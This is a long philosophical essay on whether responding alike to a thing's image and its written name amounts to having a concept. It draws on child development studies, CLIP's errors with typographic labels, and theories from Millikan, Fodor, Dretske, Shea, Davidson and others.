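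An answer scored 1 if the child said the thing had changed kind, 2 if the child was unsure and 3 if the child said it had kept its kind. Asplin (1998), in *Children's and Adults' Ability to Generalize Properties to Novel Objects*, estimated Keil's averages from his graphs and repeated the study with 15 seven-year-olds, 15 ten-year-olds and 15 adults. In one of her stories, an umbrella became a flag.

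| Age | Keil: living things | Keil: artefacts | Asplin: familiar natural things | Asplin: artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 | 1.75 | 1.4 | – | – |
| About 7 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| About 10 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.35 | 1.00 |
| Adults | – | – | 1.78 | 1.00 |

Keil's five-year-olds tended to say the raccoon had become a skunk, while his ten-year-olds nearly always said it was still a raccoon. Children of every age said an altered artefact had become something else. Asplin found the same difference between natural things and artefacts in her older groups, but the scores for natural things were much lower. Even her adults averaged below 2, so they said "it changed" more often than "it stayed the same".

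Asplin suggests the interviews explain the gap. Keil's interviewers challenged simple answers and often told the children what kind of babies or parents the animal had. This could have made the children think harder or steered them towards the expected answer. Asplin's participants had to think of such facts on their own. When she asked what kind of babies the altered animal would have, the scores rose to 1.48, 1.73 and 2.27 for the three age groups. Eight of her 45 participants consistently said the animal had changed but would have babies of its original kind.

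The safest reading of Keil's result is that it shows how much weight children give to facts about descent. He interviewed five-year-olds and ten-year-olds in much the same way, and the older children were much more likely to treat parents and babies as decisive. *Childhood Essentialism* (Gelman, 2025) describes the belief behind this, essentialism, as the intuition that a category such as tiger or gold is based on something real beneath its members' appearance.

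Artefacts are different because people make them for a purpose, and changing their shape can take that purpose away. In Asplin's example, a straightened banana is still a banana, but a straightened boomerang is a stick.

### Learning that a picture is of something

To weigh a picture against a word, a child must first understand that both stand for something else. In *Mindful of Symbols*, published in Scientific American, the psychologist Judy DeLoache describes studying this with a furnished room and a small model of it. A child watched her hide a miniature toy dog, "Little Snoopy", in the model, and then looked for "Big Snoopy" in the same place in the real room.

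In the standard version of this task, three-year-olds go straight to the right place 75% to 90% of the time, and children only six months younger do so 15% to 20% of the time. The younger children can see that the little couch looks like the big one, but they seem to have difficulty using the model as a symbol of the room. *The Credible Shrinking Room* tested this by convincing some two-and-a-half-year-olds that a machine had shrunk the room. These children took the model to be the room itself, so they didn't have to treat it as a symbol, and they found the toy much more often.

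Children can understand single pictures earlier than this. Preissler and Carey (2004), in *Do Both Pictures and Words Function as Symbols*, taught 20 two-year-olds the word "whisk" using only a line drawing. After about five pairings of word and drawing, they put the drawing next to a real whisk, which the children had not seen before, and asked for "a whisk". If the children had merely associated the sound with the drawing, they should have picked the drawing, or perhaps both because the two look similar. Eleven picked only the real whisk, nine picked both, and none picked only the drawing.

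The children might have preferred real objects, so in a second experiment the researchers first offered the drawing alongside an unfamiliar real object, a tool for a waste-disposal unit. All 17 children who answered chose the drawing. They had learned the word as a name for whisks, and they counted a drawing as a whisk only in a looser sense. One child in the first experiment held up the real whisk and said "This is a whisk", then held up the drawing and added "And this is a picture of a whisk!"

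This understanding is still fragile at that age. In later experiments, children aged 15 to 24 months did not consistently choose the real object when it differed in colour from the one in the picture.

Toddlers who accept both the drawing and the real whisk, but reach for the real one, are keeping track of the fact that one is a picture of the other. A unit that responds equally to both cannot encode that relation, so invariance alone would not produce the toddlers' behaviour. The same relation separates an apple from the word written on it.

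### The salt jar and the apple

Suppose a kitchen has a jar of fine white grains marked "salt". The grains look like they could be salt or sugar, so anyone who wants to salt the soup will rightly go by the label. But the same person should ignore the "iPod" label on the apple.

We can use invented numbers to show why one rule covers both cases. Each cue favours one answer by a factor equal to how many times more likely the cue would be if that answer were true than if the other were. If the two answers start out equally likely and the cues are independent, multiplying the factors gives the odds.

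Salt and sugar look the same, so appearance contributes a factor of 1 to the odds. If 95 in 100 jars of salt are labelled "salt", and so is one in 100 jars of sugar, the label favours salt by 95 to 1. The overall odds are 95 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

Suppose that green skin and a stalk are a million times more likely on an apple than on an iPod, and that the word "iPod" is a thousand times more likely on an iPod than on an apple. The odds are then a thousand to one in favour of the apple. The label is stronger evidence here than it was on the jar, but the apple's appearance outweighs it.

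The factors change with the setting. If a child in the house has been swapping the labels, the word "salt" is as likely to be on one jar as on the other, and its factor drops to 1. It then makes sense to taste the powder. Tasting would also overrule a label that nobody had reason to doubt, because the label is only a record of what somebody put in the jar and doesn't make the powder salt.

Which cue to trust also depends on the kind of thing being identified. Manufacturers can make a kitchen timer in the shape of an apple, so a green apple with "timer" printed on its base may well be a timer. However, nobody can grow an apple that looks and works like a timer. Looks are therefore a better guide to fruit than to gadgets, and for the altered raccoon they are a poorer guide than parentage. The viewer's prior knowledge matters too. For example, people may rely on a name badge to identify a stranger,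 but not their own sister.

Words sometimes help make something true as well as providing evidence for it. A "reserved" sign on a restaurant table is part of what makes the table reserved, so inspecting the table more closely will not show that the sign is wrong. Whether to trust words or looks depends on the kind of thing, the setting and, as the question about the shark's weight showed, what the person wants to know.

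### Is it fair to compare people with CLIP?

Stroop's students left under 1% of their answers wrong, whereas CLIP often answers with the written word. Comparing these results directly would be misleading because the items were different, the students could correct themselves, and their difficulty showed up as lost time. CLIP can't slow down or correct an answer, so any difficulty it has can only show up as an error. A researcher could make the comparison more even by giving people a deadline and forbidding corrections.

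The students also knew what the task was. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to give CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP-2, something like an instruction. The researchers made 100 pictures of colour words in various inks and scored each one against two sets of captions. One set had captions like "The text says RED", and each caption in the other named one of ten possible inks. Both models scored the correct caption higher when the captions were about the word. When the captions were about the ink and the word named a different colour, both failed to pick the right colour.

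This rules out the explanation that the list of answers never mentioned ink. But the captions change only which answers are available, not how CLIP processes the picture, so this still differs from telling a student to ignore the words. The closest thing to an instruction would be switching off the attention heads that process written words, which somebody has to do from outside the model.

Models that take a question in words offer a better comparison. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) tested such models on pictures that combined an object with a conflicting word, asking about either the object or the word. Of the 47 models, 35 were more accurate about the word by over five percentage points. Average accuracy was 82.0% for the word and 72.1% for the object. When the pictures showed colour words in conflicting ink, 37 of 43 models were about equally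 accurate on the word and the ink colour.

The researchers suggest that the models favour words on pictures of objects because they have trained on a lot of text and because reading a word is easier than recognising an object, so this may not be a bias in judgement. The size of the gap also varied widely between models. On colours, the models look more balanced than Stroop's students, for whom words disturbed the naming of ink colours far more than ink colours disturbed reading. But this compares the models' accuracy with the students' speed, and the two measures might not agree. The paper's main claim, stated in its title, is that more computation resolves the conflicts. If that holds up, the extra computation would play a similar part to the students' extra half second per item.

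People also have the advantage of being able to ask questions. Someone who sees the apple and hears "What is this?" can answer "Do you mean the fruit or the label?", or say that it's an apple with a sticker on it. A person in a kitchen can also pick the apple up, turn it over or bite it, while CLIP gets only one picture.

A comparison can also be unfair in the model's favour. A child who cannot read will always call the labelled apple an apple, but only because the writing means nothing to her, and the altered versions of CLIP that no longer read get the apple right for much the same reason. With the jar of salt, both would have to guess between salt and sugar because they could not use the label. A model that always followed the label would get the jar right and the apple wrong. An experiment that asked people and models the same questions about the same pictures would therefore need roughly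 equal numbers of both kinds of item, so that neither trusting every label nor ignoring them all could earn a high score.

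## Which theories of concepts accept sameness of response as enough?

Few philosophers hold that responding alike to a photograph, a drawing and a name is enough for having a concept, but several come close. Some think a concept is an ability to recognise the same thing through changing evidence. Others think a mental state gets its meaning from whatever reliably sets it off. On both views, a photograph and a written name are different ways of reaching the same thing, so a system that has the concept could well contain a unit that responds to both. But each theory adds a condition, and we can't tell whether the unit meets it from its responses alone.

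### Recognising the same thing again

In *On Clear and Confused Ideas*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan (2000) takes a concept of a thing to be the ability to reidentify it under varied conditions, together with some grasp of what one can learn about it. For example, we can ask how tall a person is, but not how tall gold is. Reidentification matters because most of a thing's properties are hidden at any given moment. A sleeping cat does not show that it scratches, and a man who knows Greek usually isn't speaking it. Remembering such facts helps only someone who can tell that this is the same kind of animal, or the same man, as last time. She offers this as a theory of concepts of individuals, materials and natural kinds, not of every concept.

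No single way of recognising a thing defines it. We know members of our family by their faces, voices, footsteps and handwriting, and any of these can mislead us. Words are another way of recognising things. In *A common structure for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds*, Millikan (1998) says that people recognise rain by its feel on the skin, its look through a window, its sound on the roof and, among English speakers, the sound of "Hey, guys, it's raining!" We can even have a concept through words alone, as most of us do with molybdenum.

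On Millikan's view, a cell that responds to both Halle Berry's face and her printed name does the same job in two ways. The property being tested is invariance, and *Finding order in our world* (1998), the computer scientist Bruce MacLennan's commentary on Millikan's article, treats it as what unites tracking a thing by perception and tracking it in thought.

Millikan also allows that someone can have a concept and misapply it. When her mother was three, she insisted that her father, who had come home without his beard, was "Uncle Albert". She had failed to recognise him, and it would be odd to conclude that the name, as she used it, stood for both men. Millikan compares this to a child who can only partly ride a bicycle, who has partly learned to ride rather than learned to do something else. By the same reasoning, CLIP could have a concept of an iPod and misapply it to the labelled apple.

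Millikan holds that the source of the information a concept collects, rather than the thinker's own sorting, decides what the concept is of. Her 2017 book *Beyond Concepts* replaces the shared concept with the *unicept*. *Unicepts* (Millikan 2025) describes this as one person's own link between everything they have remembered about a thing. In her *Reply to Nick Shea*, Bing has a unicept of Tweedledee and Bang has one of Tweedledum, because their information came from different twins. Likewise, units in two networks could respond identically yet be of different things, if the pictures that shaped them came from different sources.

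Millikan calls a concept confused or *equivocal* when it merges information from two sources. Her examples include someone who takes a pair of twins for one person, and scientists before they distinguished weight from mass. *With Enemies Like These, I Don't Need Friends*, her reply to critics of the 1998 article, adds the child who calls all cats "kitty" and so stores facts about house cats with facts about the lions at the zoo.

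CLIP's neuron for spiders and Spider-Man may be another case of an equivocal concept, but its responses alone don't settle this. A concept is equivocal only if the system treats what it learns about one thing as true of the other. A person can think of Spider-Man whenever she sees a spider without believing that he has eight legs. To test CLIP, researchers could train a copy to match photographs of real spiders with captions containing an invented word. If pictures of Spider-Man then matched the new word better than before, and pictures of Batman did not, the network would be applying what it learned about spiders to Spider-Man.

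Millikan therefore supports the test only up to a point. In *Content and Vehicle in Perception* (2000), a chapter of the same book, she questions the traditional assumption that reidentifying a thing means repeating some response to it, which she calls the "repetition view". A system can repeat a response without taking the two occasions to involve the same thing. She cares whether it can combine what it learned on each occasion. Someone who knows that yogurt is good to eat and that there is yogurt in the refrigerator will stay hungry unless she grasps that both facts are about the same stuff.

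She also notes that perception shows where a thing is in relation to the perceiver, and language normally does not. Hearing "it's raining" from a friend on the telephone is a way of learning about rain, but it doesn't tell you that it is raining where you are. When CLIP classifies the apple as an iPod, it seems to treat a mention of an iPod as the presence of one.

Millikan's theory is also hard to apply to single units. A review of her 2017 book *Beyond Concepts* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds that she describes unicepts sometimes as links between pieces of information, sometimes as faculties, and most often as components of thoughts. An artificial neuron could be a component of a thought, but it is much too small to be a faculty. In *Commentary on Ruth Millikan's 'Unicepts'*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea asks whether the coherence checks she relies on can settle precisely enough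 what a thought is about, for example when it concerns a particular shade of colour or a short-lived musical genre.

### Leaving out what does not matter

An older tradition, which includes empiricists such as John Locke, explains concepts by abstraction. On this view, we form general ideas from experience of particular things by leaving out their differences. Locke's example of a triangle caused trouble because the general idea has to cover triangles with equal sides and triangles with unequal sides, and his wording suggested that the idea had both. George Berkeley and David Hume replied that we reason with particular triangles that stand in for the rest, but they could not explain how the mind picks suitable ones.

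Buckner argues in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018) that deep convolutional networks, which are built for images, show how abstraction can work. Each layer converts its input into a form that is less affected by *nuisance variation*, such as changes in position, size or angle that make no difference to what a thing is. He calls this *transformational abstraction*.

Suppose, for example, that a filter in the network responds to one pattern, such as a vertical edge, at many positions in the picture, and gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2 at three neighbouring positions. The next step passes on only the highest value, 0.8. If the edge moves one place to the left, the filter gives 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and the network still passes on 0.8. After many such steps, chairs photographed from very different angles can produce similar activity. On this account, the network has learned a series of conversions that lead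 from each particular chair to a common result, so it doesn't need an impossible picture of a chair with all shapes at once.

Buckner thinks such abstraction is also useful beyond sorting pictures. The Go-playing program AlphaGo combined networks of this type with a search through possible future moves. Using the networks without the search, it still won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that simulated over 100,000 games for each turn.

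The argument is harder to extend from views of a chair to the word "chair". Taking the highest of several values gives tolerance to differences between the inputs, whether or not they have a shape in common. One of the three spider detectors described earlier did this when it output the higher of its shape score and its word score. A network can therefore become tolerant of the difference between a spider and its name as easily as of a change in position. But whether it should ignore that difference depends on the task. The difference often doesn't matter for guessing a caption, but it is crucial for deciding whether to put a hand into a box that may contain either a spider or the word "spider".

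Buckner limits himself to how an individual system represents categories. He says he is not trying to show how networks could have concepts in the sense that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, which requires agreement between thinkers and objective standards of correctness.

In his 2002 book *Furnishing the Mind*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz offers an empiricist theory of concepts. He argues that concepts are built from stored perceptual representations and that their function is to detect the things they represent. We also perceive printed and spoken words, so a memory of the word "spider" could be part of the concept that detects spiders.

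Prinz recognizes that what a detector responds to does not settle what it represents, since a spider detector may also respond to a ball of black wool. He adds a condition about origin: a concept represents the kind of thing that first caused the thinker to form it. This gives a clear answer for a child who forms the concept when she meets her first spider, but not for CLIP, because training adjusts a neuron slightly at each step, over hundreds of millions of pictures, and no single picture created it. If comic books happened to have an early influence, Prinz's condition might even make neuron 244 a Spider-Man detector that also responds to spiders.

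### Features as a kind of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the view that understanding is a grasp of connections, and distinguish understanding of concepts, facts and principles. On their account, a model understands a concept when it forms a feature that connects the different ways a thing can appear. They cite Millikan for the idea that such a feature lets the model keep track of the same thing.

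Their main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which they find both sensitive and specific to the bridge. Training favors forming this feature because the same predictions are useful whether a text names the bridge or describes it as the orange one in San Francisco.

Beckmann and Queloz do not treat sameness of response as enough, because they take seriously a sceptic's objection that any system that compresses data well will contain quantities that correlate with things in the world, and that correlation is not yet representation. They therefore also ask whether the feature causes the model's behaviour, and point to the steering experiment in which the model described itself as the bridge. Only some theories of concepts add the condition that a concept can be applied incorrectly. On this condition, Beckmann and Queloz cite Mollo and Millière, who argue that training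 selects internal states for what they do, much as evolution selects organs, so a state can be in error when it responds to something other than what it was selected to respond to.

This list includes much more than invariance and selectivity, and there would be good reason to think that a feature meeting every item was more than a correlate. But the list doesn't include a conflict trial, in which the name and the appearance point to different things. Raising the feature's activity shows that the model uses the feature, but not that the model uses it properly in such a trial.

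In the same paper, Beckmann and Queloz suggest that when a feature stands for an individual thing, the strength of its activity roughly reflects how much the input gives evidence for that thing or makes it salient. An ordinary photograph of the bridge does both, but a postcard of the bridge lying on a table in Paris makes it salient without being evidence that it is nearby. They also say that a model learns a distinction only if it helps to predict the output. If captions rarely depend on whether a thing was present or only mentioned, training does little to make the model distinguish the two.

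### What sets the unit off

Information-based theories tie meaning directly to causes, not abilities. Under the strict definition that the philosopher Fred Dretske gave in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), leaving aside what the receiver already knows, a signal carries the information that something is a spider only if, given the signal, the probability that it is a spider is 1. If smoke sometimes comes from dry ice, it does not carry the information that there is a fire.

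Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit fires strongly for 1,000 pictures in a collection. Of these, 700 show spiders, 200 show only the written word "spider" and 100 show Spider-Man. When the unit fires, the probability that the picture shows a spider is 70%. The unit therefore carries the information that the picture shows "a spider, the word 'spider' or Spider-Man", because only that description has a probability of 1.

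If a state means whatever causes it, it can never be wrong, because everything that causes it becomes part of its meaning. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, after the logicians' name for an "or" statement. When an apple labelled "spider" sets the unit off, we want to call the response a mistake. But we could equally add "or an apple labelled 'spider'" to the unit's meaning, which would make the response correct. The same problem arises in the brain. When a patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, the cells that fired would, on this theory, mean "one of those two buildings".

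Dretske's first solution was to separate learning from later use. During learning, a teacher corrects the child who calls a beetle a spider, until only spiders set off the response. The state behind the response means what it carried information about at the end of learning, so a later response to something else can be an error. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that nothing marks the moment when learning ends, and that a beetle would have set off the response during learning too if the child had seen one in the right light.

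The first objection is much weaker for an artificial network, whose learning clearly ends when engineers stop changing its weights. The solution still does not give the answer we might want. Nobody corrected CLIP for responding to written words, and responding to them helped it find the right captions. If the learning period fixes the meaning, that meaning includes the word "spider" from the start.

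### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, set out in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and refined in *A Theory of Content* (1990), is to compare the different causes of a state and work out which depends on which. It applies to the spider unit as follows.

Both spiders and the written word "spider" set off the unit. If spiders stopped setting it off, the word would stop too, provided it had affected the unit only because of its connection with spiders. If instead the word stopped setting it off, perhaps because English speakers had adopted a different word, spiders should still do so. The response to the word then depends on the response to spiders, but not the other way round. Fodor calls this *asymmetric dependence*, and he takes it to show that the unit means "spider". By the same reasoning, the response to the temple is an error if the cells fired for it only because they fired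 for the Opera House.

In a network, researchers can break the links. They would need to disable the parts that supply information about shape, check whether the unit still responds to the written word, then restore those parts and do the same with the parts used for reading.

| With shape recognition off, the response to the word | With reading off, the response to spiders | The unit means |
|---|---|---|
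| disappears | survives | "spider" |
| survives | disappears | the word "spider" |
| survives | survives | "spider or the word 'spider'" |

If both responses disappeared together, the researchers would probably have damaged something both rely on, and would need a cleaner way to separate them.

Only one of the two experiments needed has been done. CLIP still recognised ordinary photographs with its text-reading heads switched off, which rules out the second row for the network as a whole, though not for every unit in it. The reverse experiment would disable shape recognition instead. Words and objects seem to reach CLIP's later layers by separate routes, so the written word would probably still reach them. If it did, a unit that receives input from both routes would fall in the third row, and Fodor's theory would give it the disjunctive meaning.

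A defender of the spider reading could answer that cutting a route tests the wrong thing. On this view, what matters is why the word affects the unit, and it does so because people write "spider" on and under pictures of spiders. We could test this by training a new network on captions that use a different word for spiders. Its spider unit would presumably respond to that word instead, so the link to the word does depend on how people talk about spiders.

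This reply does not help Fodor, who says that the dependence must hold among a system's present dispositions, not in its history. It is also weaker than it seems, because in CLIP's training the picture of a spider and the written word are each useful for predicting the caption. If captions never mentioned spiders, training would do little to make the network respond to either. Both responses may therefore depend on the captions, rather than one depending on the other.

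More generally, Fodor's theory specifies which pattern of dependence gives a state its meaning, but not what in a brain or a network would produce that pattern. In a reader, a plausible cause is her knowledge that the word stands for spiders. If so, the explanation already relies on much of what we wanted to explain.

### What the unit is used for

In Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, the content of an internal state depends on what the system does with it. A system performs certain tasks reliably because evolution, learning or its own survival has stabilised them. Its internal states correlate with many things, but the correlations that fix a state's content are the ones that explain directly, rather than through some further correlation, how the system performs those tasks.

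Training has stabilised CLIP's matching of pictures with their captions, and the spider unit's correlation with spiders explains the success of that matching only by way of the captions. Shea's theory therefore gives a reason to think that the unit stands for a likely caption, and that its response to the labelled apple can be correct.

The answer may change if the same unit is part of another system. Suppose a robot clears cellars of spiders and learns from whether it has caught one. If it read "spider" on a cardboard box, it would hunt for a spider that wasn't there. The unit's correlation with real spiders explains the robot's success, so its response to the word is a mistake. The version of CLIP that diagnoses skin lesions is a real example, because its task is to identify what is on the skin, and a word written beside the lesion that contradicts the diagnosis can only do harm.

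This view makes errors easy to understand. It also explains why people disagree about the labelled apple, since some are thinking of the caption task and others of what is on the table. The drawback is that a unit's content depends on how we describe the task. "Match each picture with its caption" and "describe what each picture shows" fit most of CLIP's training equally well, but they imply different answers about the apple. To choose between them, we would have to study cases where captions don't match the objects shown and find out which outcomes training rewarded.

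### Why recognising things may not be enough: the pet fish

Fodor thought that causes determine what a mental state means, but he denied that having a concept consists in being able to recognise things that fall under it. His argument, made in several papers and in his 1998 book *Concepts*, is based on how concepts combine.

People can think an unlimited number of new thoughts, and the usual explanation is that they build them from concepts they already have. Anyone who has the concepts of a pet and of a fish, for example, can combine them to think of a pet fish. Whatever it takes to have a concept must therefore carry over from the parts to the combination. The ability to recognise instances does not, because someone may be good at recognising typical pets, such as dogs, and typical fish, such as trout, and still be unable to pick out a pet fish. A good example of a pet fish is a goldfish,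 which is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. Fodor concludes that having a concept cannot consist in being able to recognise its instances.

Invented scores for a pet detector and a fish detector illustrate the problem. A pet fish has to be both a pet and a fish, so we look for one by taking the lower of the two scores.

| Picture | Pet | Fish | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
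| Trout in a river | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Goldfish in a bowl | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Cat with a trout in its mouth | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The goldfish scores highest among the first three pictures, so the combination might pass a test that only ranks pictures. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, both detectors handle the dog and the trout correctly, but the combination misses the goldfish. The cat picture is a worse problem because it easily scores highest, since it contains a pet and a fish, although nothing in it is both. The detectors show that both features are present, but not whether they belong to one object. A model also needs that information to tell an apple labelled "iPod" from an iPod labelled "apple".

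Prinz replies that Fodor asks for too much. Concepts must be able to combine, but people do not have to recognise every combination from its parts. We first look for memories of actual pet fish, and if we have none, we work something out from what we know about pets and fish. This is a fair description of what people do, but it leaves open how someone who has never seen a pet fish knows that it would have to be a single animal that is both a pet and a fish.

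Millikan can answer the problem differently, because her theory covers only one kind of concept. In her reply to critics, she distinguishes concepts that track something in nature from concepts that merely classify, and uses red sulphur as an example. A person may think of it simply as sulphur that is red, which takes only the concepts of sulphur and of red. A person may also think of it as a stuff in its own right, with its own properties, and learn to recognise it without knowing that it is sulphur. "Pet fish" plausibly belongs with the first way of thinking, since it takes only the concepts of a pet and of a fish and a way to combine them, not a special ability to recognise pet fish. Fodor can answer that "pet" itself fits her theory badly, since an animal is a pet because of how its owner treats it, which may not show in how it looks.

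Fodor's own view gives recognition a smaller role. On this view, a mind has the concept of a spider when one of its states stands in the right causal relation to spiders, however that relation comes about. It may depend on eyesight, a microscope, a field guide or other people's testimony. A unit that responds alike to spiders and to their name could therefore be part of what connects a system to spiders, but another system could have the same concept without one.

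## Must one also know which cue settles the question?

On Fodor's view, a mind can have the concept of a spider no matter how it came to be connected with spiders. Other philosophers require more, because a system can respond to a thing reliably without understanding when its responses are wrong. Of the labelled apple, they might say that anyone who has the concept of an iPod must know that a paper label doesn't turn an apple into an iPod.

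Whether this is a fair demand depends on what "know" means. It could mean *cue weighing*, in which the system goes by the authoritative cue when cues conflict. For example, it calls the labelled apple an apple but relies on the label for a jar of white grains. The system need not be aware that it is weighing cues. "Know" could also mean *self-correction*, in which the system notices and changes some of its own misclassifications, like a cook who tastes the "salt", finds it sweet and reaches for another jar. Or it could mean *explanation*, in which the system understands why one cue settles the matter. The cook understands this if she knows that the label only records what somebody put in the jar, while the taste comes from the grains themselves.

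Explaining the answer takes the most insight and weighing the cues takes the least, but a thinker can meet a harder requirement and fail an easier one. Stroop's students understood why the ink settled the answer, yet some of them left errors uncorrected. A detector that uses shape whenever an object is visible gets every labelled apple right, but it can't notice or explain a mistake.

### Davidson's argument from surprise

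In *Rational Animals* (1982), the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that having a concept requires self-correction and much more. He starts with a story from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, the cat swerves out of sight and climbs a maple, and the dog barks up the oak. Malcolm would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson asks whether, if the oak is also the oldest tree nearby, the dog believes that the cat climbed the oldest tree. He finds it hard to make sense of the question. He argues that thinking of something as a tree requires many other beliefs, such as that trees grow and need water, and he sees no way to tell whether a dog has them.

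Davidson's main argument is about surprise. Someone who believes there is a coin in her pocket is surprised to find the pocket empty. Davidson distinguishes this from being startled, because she notices a contrast between what she believed and what she believes now. She therefore has a belief about a belief, which requires the concept of belief. A belief can be false whatever the believer thinks, so she must also have the idea of a truth that does not depend on her. Davidson thinks that only creatures who communicate in language can have this idea. He concludes that only they have beliefs, and he thinks a creature has concepts if and only if it has beliefs.

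In *The Emergence of Thought*, Donald Davidson says that mice are very good at telling cats from trees, lions and snakes, but he denies that this gives them the concept of a cat. To have that concept, he argues, a creature must be able to make sense of the idea of judging something to be a cat when it isn't.

His later essay *What Thought Requires* explains why with the example of an octopus. Trainers can teach an octopus to respond differently to the letters V and W. If it then picks a W where they taught it to pick a V, they call this an error. But the choice is wrong only by their idea of which shapes belong together, and it fits some other rule. Davidson concludes that "the creature itself must be able to recognize error". The octopus's choice raises a form of the disjunction problem, as does CLIP's answer to the labelled apple.

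Davidson thinks the idea of error requires a second person. If two people see a lion and one of them, in poor light, reacts as he would to a gazelle, the difference between their reactions makes it possible to think that one of them is wrong. Davidson says this situation is necessary but not sufficient for having concepts.

Davidson puts the word "argument" in quotation marks and concedes that readers can challenge his argument at several points. The philosopher Adina Roskies challenges it by asking what "the concept of belief" means. She considers several meanings, some more demanding than others, and uses studies of children and animals to argue that Davidson's reasoning fails on each of them. The premises are all true only if the meaning shifts from one step to the next, and then the conclusion doesn't follow.

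The step from surprise to a belief about a belief looks especially weak. A creature could register a mismatch between what it expected and what it finds without thinking of its expectation as a belief. Davidson could answer that registering a mismatch is not yet recognising an error. Much of the later debate is about what more, short of language, a creature would need to recognise an error.

### Allen's test for animals

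The philosopher Colin Allen proposed an answer that researchers can test on animals. Allen and Hauser (1991) had already looked at how biologists could use terms such as "concept" for animals without reading too much of the human mind into them. In *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), Allen suggests that we may reasonably credit an animal with a concept of some kind of thing, X, if it

1. systematically tells some Xs from some non-Xs,
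2. can detect some of its own errors in doing so, and
3. can learn to tell them apart better because it detects those errors.

Allen offers these conditions as evidence, not as a definition. Blood on someone's socks can be a good reason to suspect him of murder, although murder doesn't consist in having blood on one's socks. Allen thinks an animal that meets the conditions must have some internal standard, independent of what it currently perceives, to compare its perceptions with, and he regards that standard as a concept.

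The third condition matters because detecting conflicts is easy. A supermarket self-checkout stops the sale if the weight in the bagging area doesn't match the scanned barcode. In a sense it catches a label that disagrees with a thing, which CLIP often fails to do, but catching the mismatch doesn't make the checkout any better at recognising groceries.

Allen's conditions also give a partial reply to the point about the octopus. If an animal changes some of its responses and keeps others, the changes show which responses were mistakes by its standard. But it is hard to show that the animal noticed a mistake. Suppose a young monkey gives the alarm call for eagles whenever it sees a large bird, and later does so only for eagles. It may have noticed that the other birds were harmless. Or the call may have faded for birds that never attacked, in which case the monkey improved without noticing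 any mistake.

Psychologists face the same difficulty when they test whether animals monitor their own uncertainty. *Animal Metacognition*, by Smith, Beran and colleagues, describes such tests on apes, capuchin and macaque monkeys, a dolphin, pigeons and rats. For example, a monkey might earn food by sorting patterns into dense and sparse, with a third key that lets it skip a trial. If it skips mostly borderline patterns, it may know when it is unsure, or it may have learned to press the third key for those patterns because they often brought no food in the past. Smith and colleagues accept that some of the experiments are open to this objection. The evidence would be better if the monkey also skipped hard trials of a kind it had never met.

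### What else a thinker does with a concept

Other philosophers look at the inferences a thinker draws after the sorting. Christopher Peacocke, in his 1992 book *A Study of Concepts*, describes a concept by what a thinker must do to possess it. Someone who has the concept "and" finds it compelling to infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet", and needs no further reason. Robert Brandom, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among those who take concepts to be abilities, gives inference an even larger role. Someone could train a parrot to say "that's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot might be as reliable as a person, but it would not conclude that the thing is coloured, or that it isn't green, so Brandom denies that it has the concept.

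Inferences also help a thinker catch mistakes. Someone who takes the labelled apple for an iPod can infer that it has a battery and plays music, and she will soon find that it doesn't. A system that outputs "iPod" and infers nothing further can't discover its mistake this way.

Wilfrid Sellars, who influenced Brandom, came closest to arguing that one must be able to explain why a cue settles the question. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he imagines a man who sells ties in a shop that has just installed electric lighting. The man calls a tie green, but when a neighbour takes him outside with it, he sees in daylight that it is blue. Sellars argues that having the concept of green includes knowing the conditions in which we can tell a thing's colour by looking. This requires more than weighing cues, because the seller has to know that daylight settles the question. But he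 doesn't have to know why it does, and for most of history nobody could have told him. The example therefore supports the view that one must know which cue settles the question, but leaves open whether one must also be able to explain why.

Gareth Evans required in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that a thinker be able to recombine concepts. If she can think that this apple is green and that this iPod is scratched, she must also be able to think that this apple is scratched and that this iPod is green. Camp (2009), in *Putting Thoughts to Work*, distinguishes minimal from more substantial ways of meeting this requirement. An animal that recognises green fruit and blue insects might form the thought of a blue fruit only when it sees one. A creature that can form that thought without seeing one, and can do something useful with it, meets the requirement more fully. Shea (2022) similarly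 argues that using concepts to work out what to do, when nothing in view prompts the thought, matters as much as categorising. He adds that experiments have concentrated on categorising because participants need something to respond to.

Quilty-Dunn doesn't accept these conditions. He holds that concepts are simply representations of a certain sort, which require no particular mental abilities. He argues that the representations with which we perceive objects are already conceptual, and that they develop before a creature can use them in inference. If he is right, an infant who fails every test of inference and recombination may still have concepts, so failing the tests is weaker evidence that a system lacks a concept. But it would be no easier to find a concept by recording a unit, because a concept would still need the right structure, and a list of pictures that excite the unit doesn't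 reveal that structure.

### Elms, beeches and arthritis

The best argument against requiring explanation starts from how little people know about the things they think about. Hilary Putnam said in 1975 that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. Yet when he used the word "elm" he meant elms, and he could wonder whether there were elms in the park and be wrong about it. Putnam explained this by a division of labour in language, in which some people can tell the trees apart and everyone else relies on them.

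Tyler Burge took this further in 1979. A patient who has had arthritis for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient accepts this and asks what is wrong with his thigh. Burge thinks the patient had a false belief about arthritis all along, so he already had the concept. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and history, in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh. There the man's statement might be true, and he would be expressing a different thought. So what someone thinks depends partly on how other people use the word.

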